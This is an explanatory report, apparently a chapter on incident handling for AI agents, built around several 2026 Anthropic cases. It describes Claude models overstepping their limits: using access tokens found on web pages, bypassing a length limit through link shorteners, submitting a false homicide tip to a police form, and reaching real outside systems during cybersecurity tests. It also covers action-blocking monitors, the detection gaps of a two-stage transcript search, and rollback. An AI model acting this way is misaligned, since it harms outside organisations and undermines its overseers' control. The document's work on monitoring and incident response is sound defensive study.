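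| Used access tokens it found in a public web page to reach data that normally costs money | Refuse any token that the user did not supply | Breaks some maps and dashboards that give every visitor a token |
| Used link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses | Apply the limit to the full address behind the short link | An extra lookup, which itself needs a safe place to run |

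A rule against sending forms would have been especially useful on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as Claude producing sample content without trying to deceive anyone, but a monitor that blocks forms would work whatever the intent.

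Anthropic has added checks that detect and block such actions during most evaluations and internal work with its most advanced models. Anthropic's earlier post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a check of this type for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. The check blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic is also repairing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. This should reduce the behaviour itself, but only in models trained afterwards.

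In Anthropic's tests, its new checks blocked every reported case. This test is necessary but easy, since the company knew those cases when it built the checks. Checks can do much worse on unfamiliar cases. Yang's rules missed only 6.1% of harmful actions in a collection whose failures the developers had already used to add rules, but 52.9% in the unfamiliar collection. A firm should test a patch on new variations of the failure, written by someone who hasn't seen the patch, and then on ordinary work.

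### Keeping and sharing records of failures

A useful record of a failure includes the input, each layer's decision, the versions in use, the action that followed and the repair. With these records, the firm can replay old failures after every update and see which layers tend to miss the same attacks.

Other firms can learn from the records too. Search Engine Journal notes that developers normally run public web-search tests on the live internet, so other companies' models may have done similar things without anyone noticing. However, publishing some details could expose weaknesses in the affected organisations' systems, so Anthropic left those out along with most of the organisations' names, partly at their request. It notified each agency involved. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to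 notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models.

### Time to detection

The harm from a repeated failure grows with the time it takes to notice. If an agent misbehaves once a week, a firm that notices after 72 days has about ten cases to clean up, while a firm that notices within a day has one. Three cases at Anthropic in 2026 took months:

| Incident | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
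|---|---|---|
| A Claude model got into an outside system in January | August | About seven months |
| Similar incidents from April onwards | July | Up to about three months |
| The false police tip of 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

The police learned of the tip only on 7 October, nine days later still, and called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). They had missed the tip too. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in their records after Anthropic's call. The police site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, which did more to limit the harm than anything on Anthropic's side.

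The January and April incidents were break-ins during cybersecurity tests, and all of them happened because the tests were not isolated from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests, that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, and that a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop customers from using Claude for hacking, as is standard in such tests. Isolation was therefore the main protection for outside systems, and little else protected them when it failed.

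Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing transcripts and found signs of the problem. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found the January incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

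The false tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic published that result. The search may not have covered the test in question, or may have passed over a filled-in web form as too mild. A two-stage search also misses more than either stage alone, because a transcript has to be flagged twice. If each stage misses 10% and the misses are independent, the search misses 19%. When Claude reviews Claude's transcripts, the reviewer may also overlook the same things as the model under review, as Yang's judges did with one another. If people reviewed a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, the firm could estimate how much such a search missed.

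### Rolling back

Sometimes a firm can't repair a failure quickly and has to withdraw a feature or go back to an earlier version. Anthropic ended the automated test that had produced the false tip. It also extended a suspension of live internet access from some high-risk evaluations to all its internal ones, until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. This blunt measure means Anthropic can't run tests that need the live web for now, but it took effect at once and didn't depend on anyone understanding why Claude had behaved as it did. Anthropic announced no changes to web access in its customer products.

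A firm can prepare for a rollback by storing the model version, rules, thresholds and instructions of each release together, because an old model with new rules is a combination that nobody has tested. Firms that rent a model have less control over its version. When Yang requested one of the judges by its general name, the provider used a different version for 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of them the only sign of the change was the response field that names the model. A firm should record that field for every call, request an exact version where the provider offers one, and repeat its tests whenever the version changes.

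Going back to an earlier version doesn't undo what the product has already done. Anthropic could stop the test, but it couldn't take back the tip. A short delay before actions like this leaves time to cancel them. If the invoice agent's payments wait until the end of the day, a firm that discovers at noon that the agent was fooled can cancel that morning's payments. The delay also means that honest suppliers are paid a few hours later.
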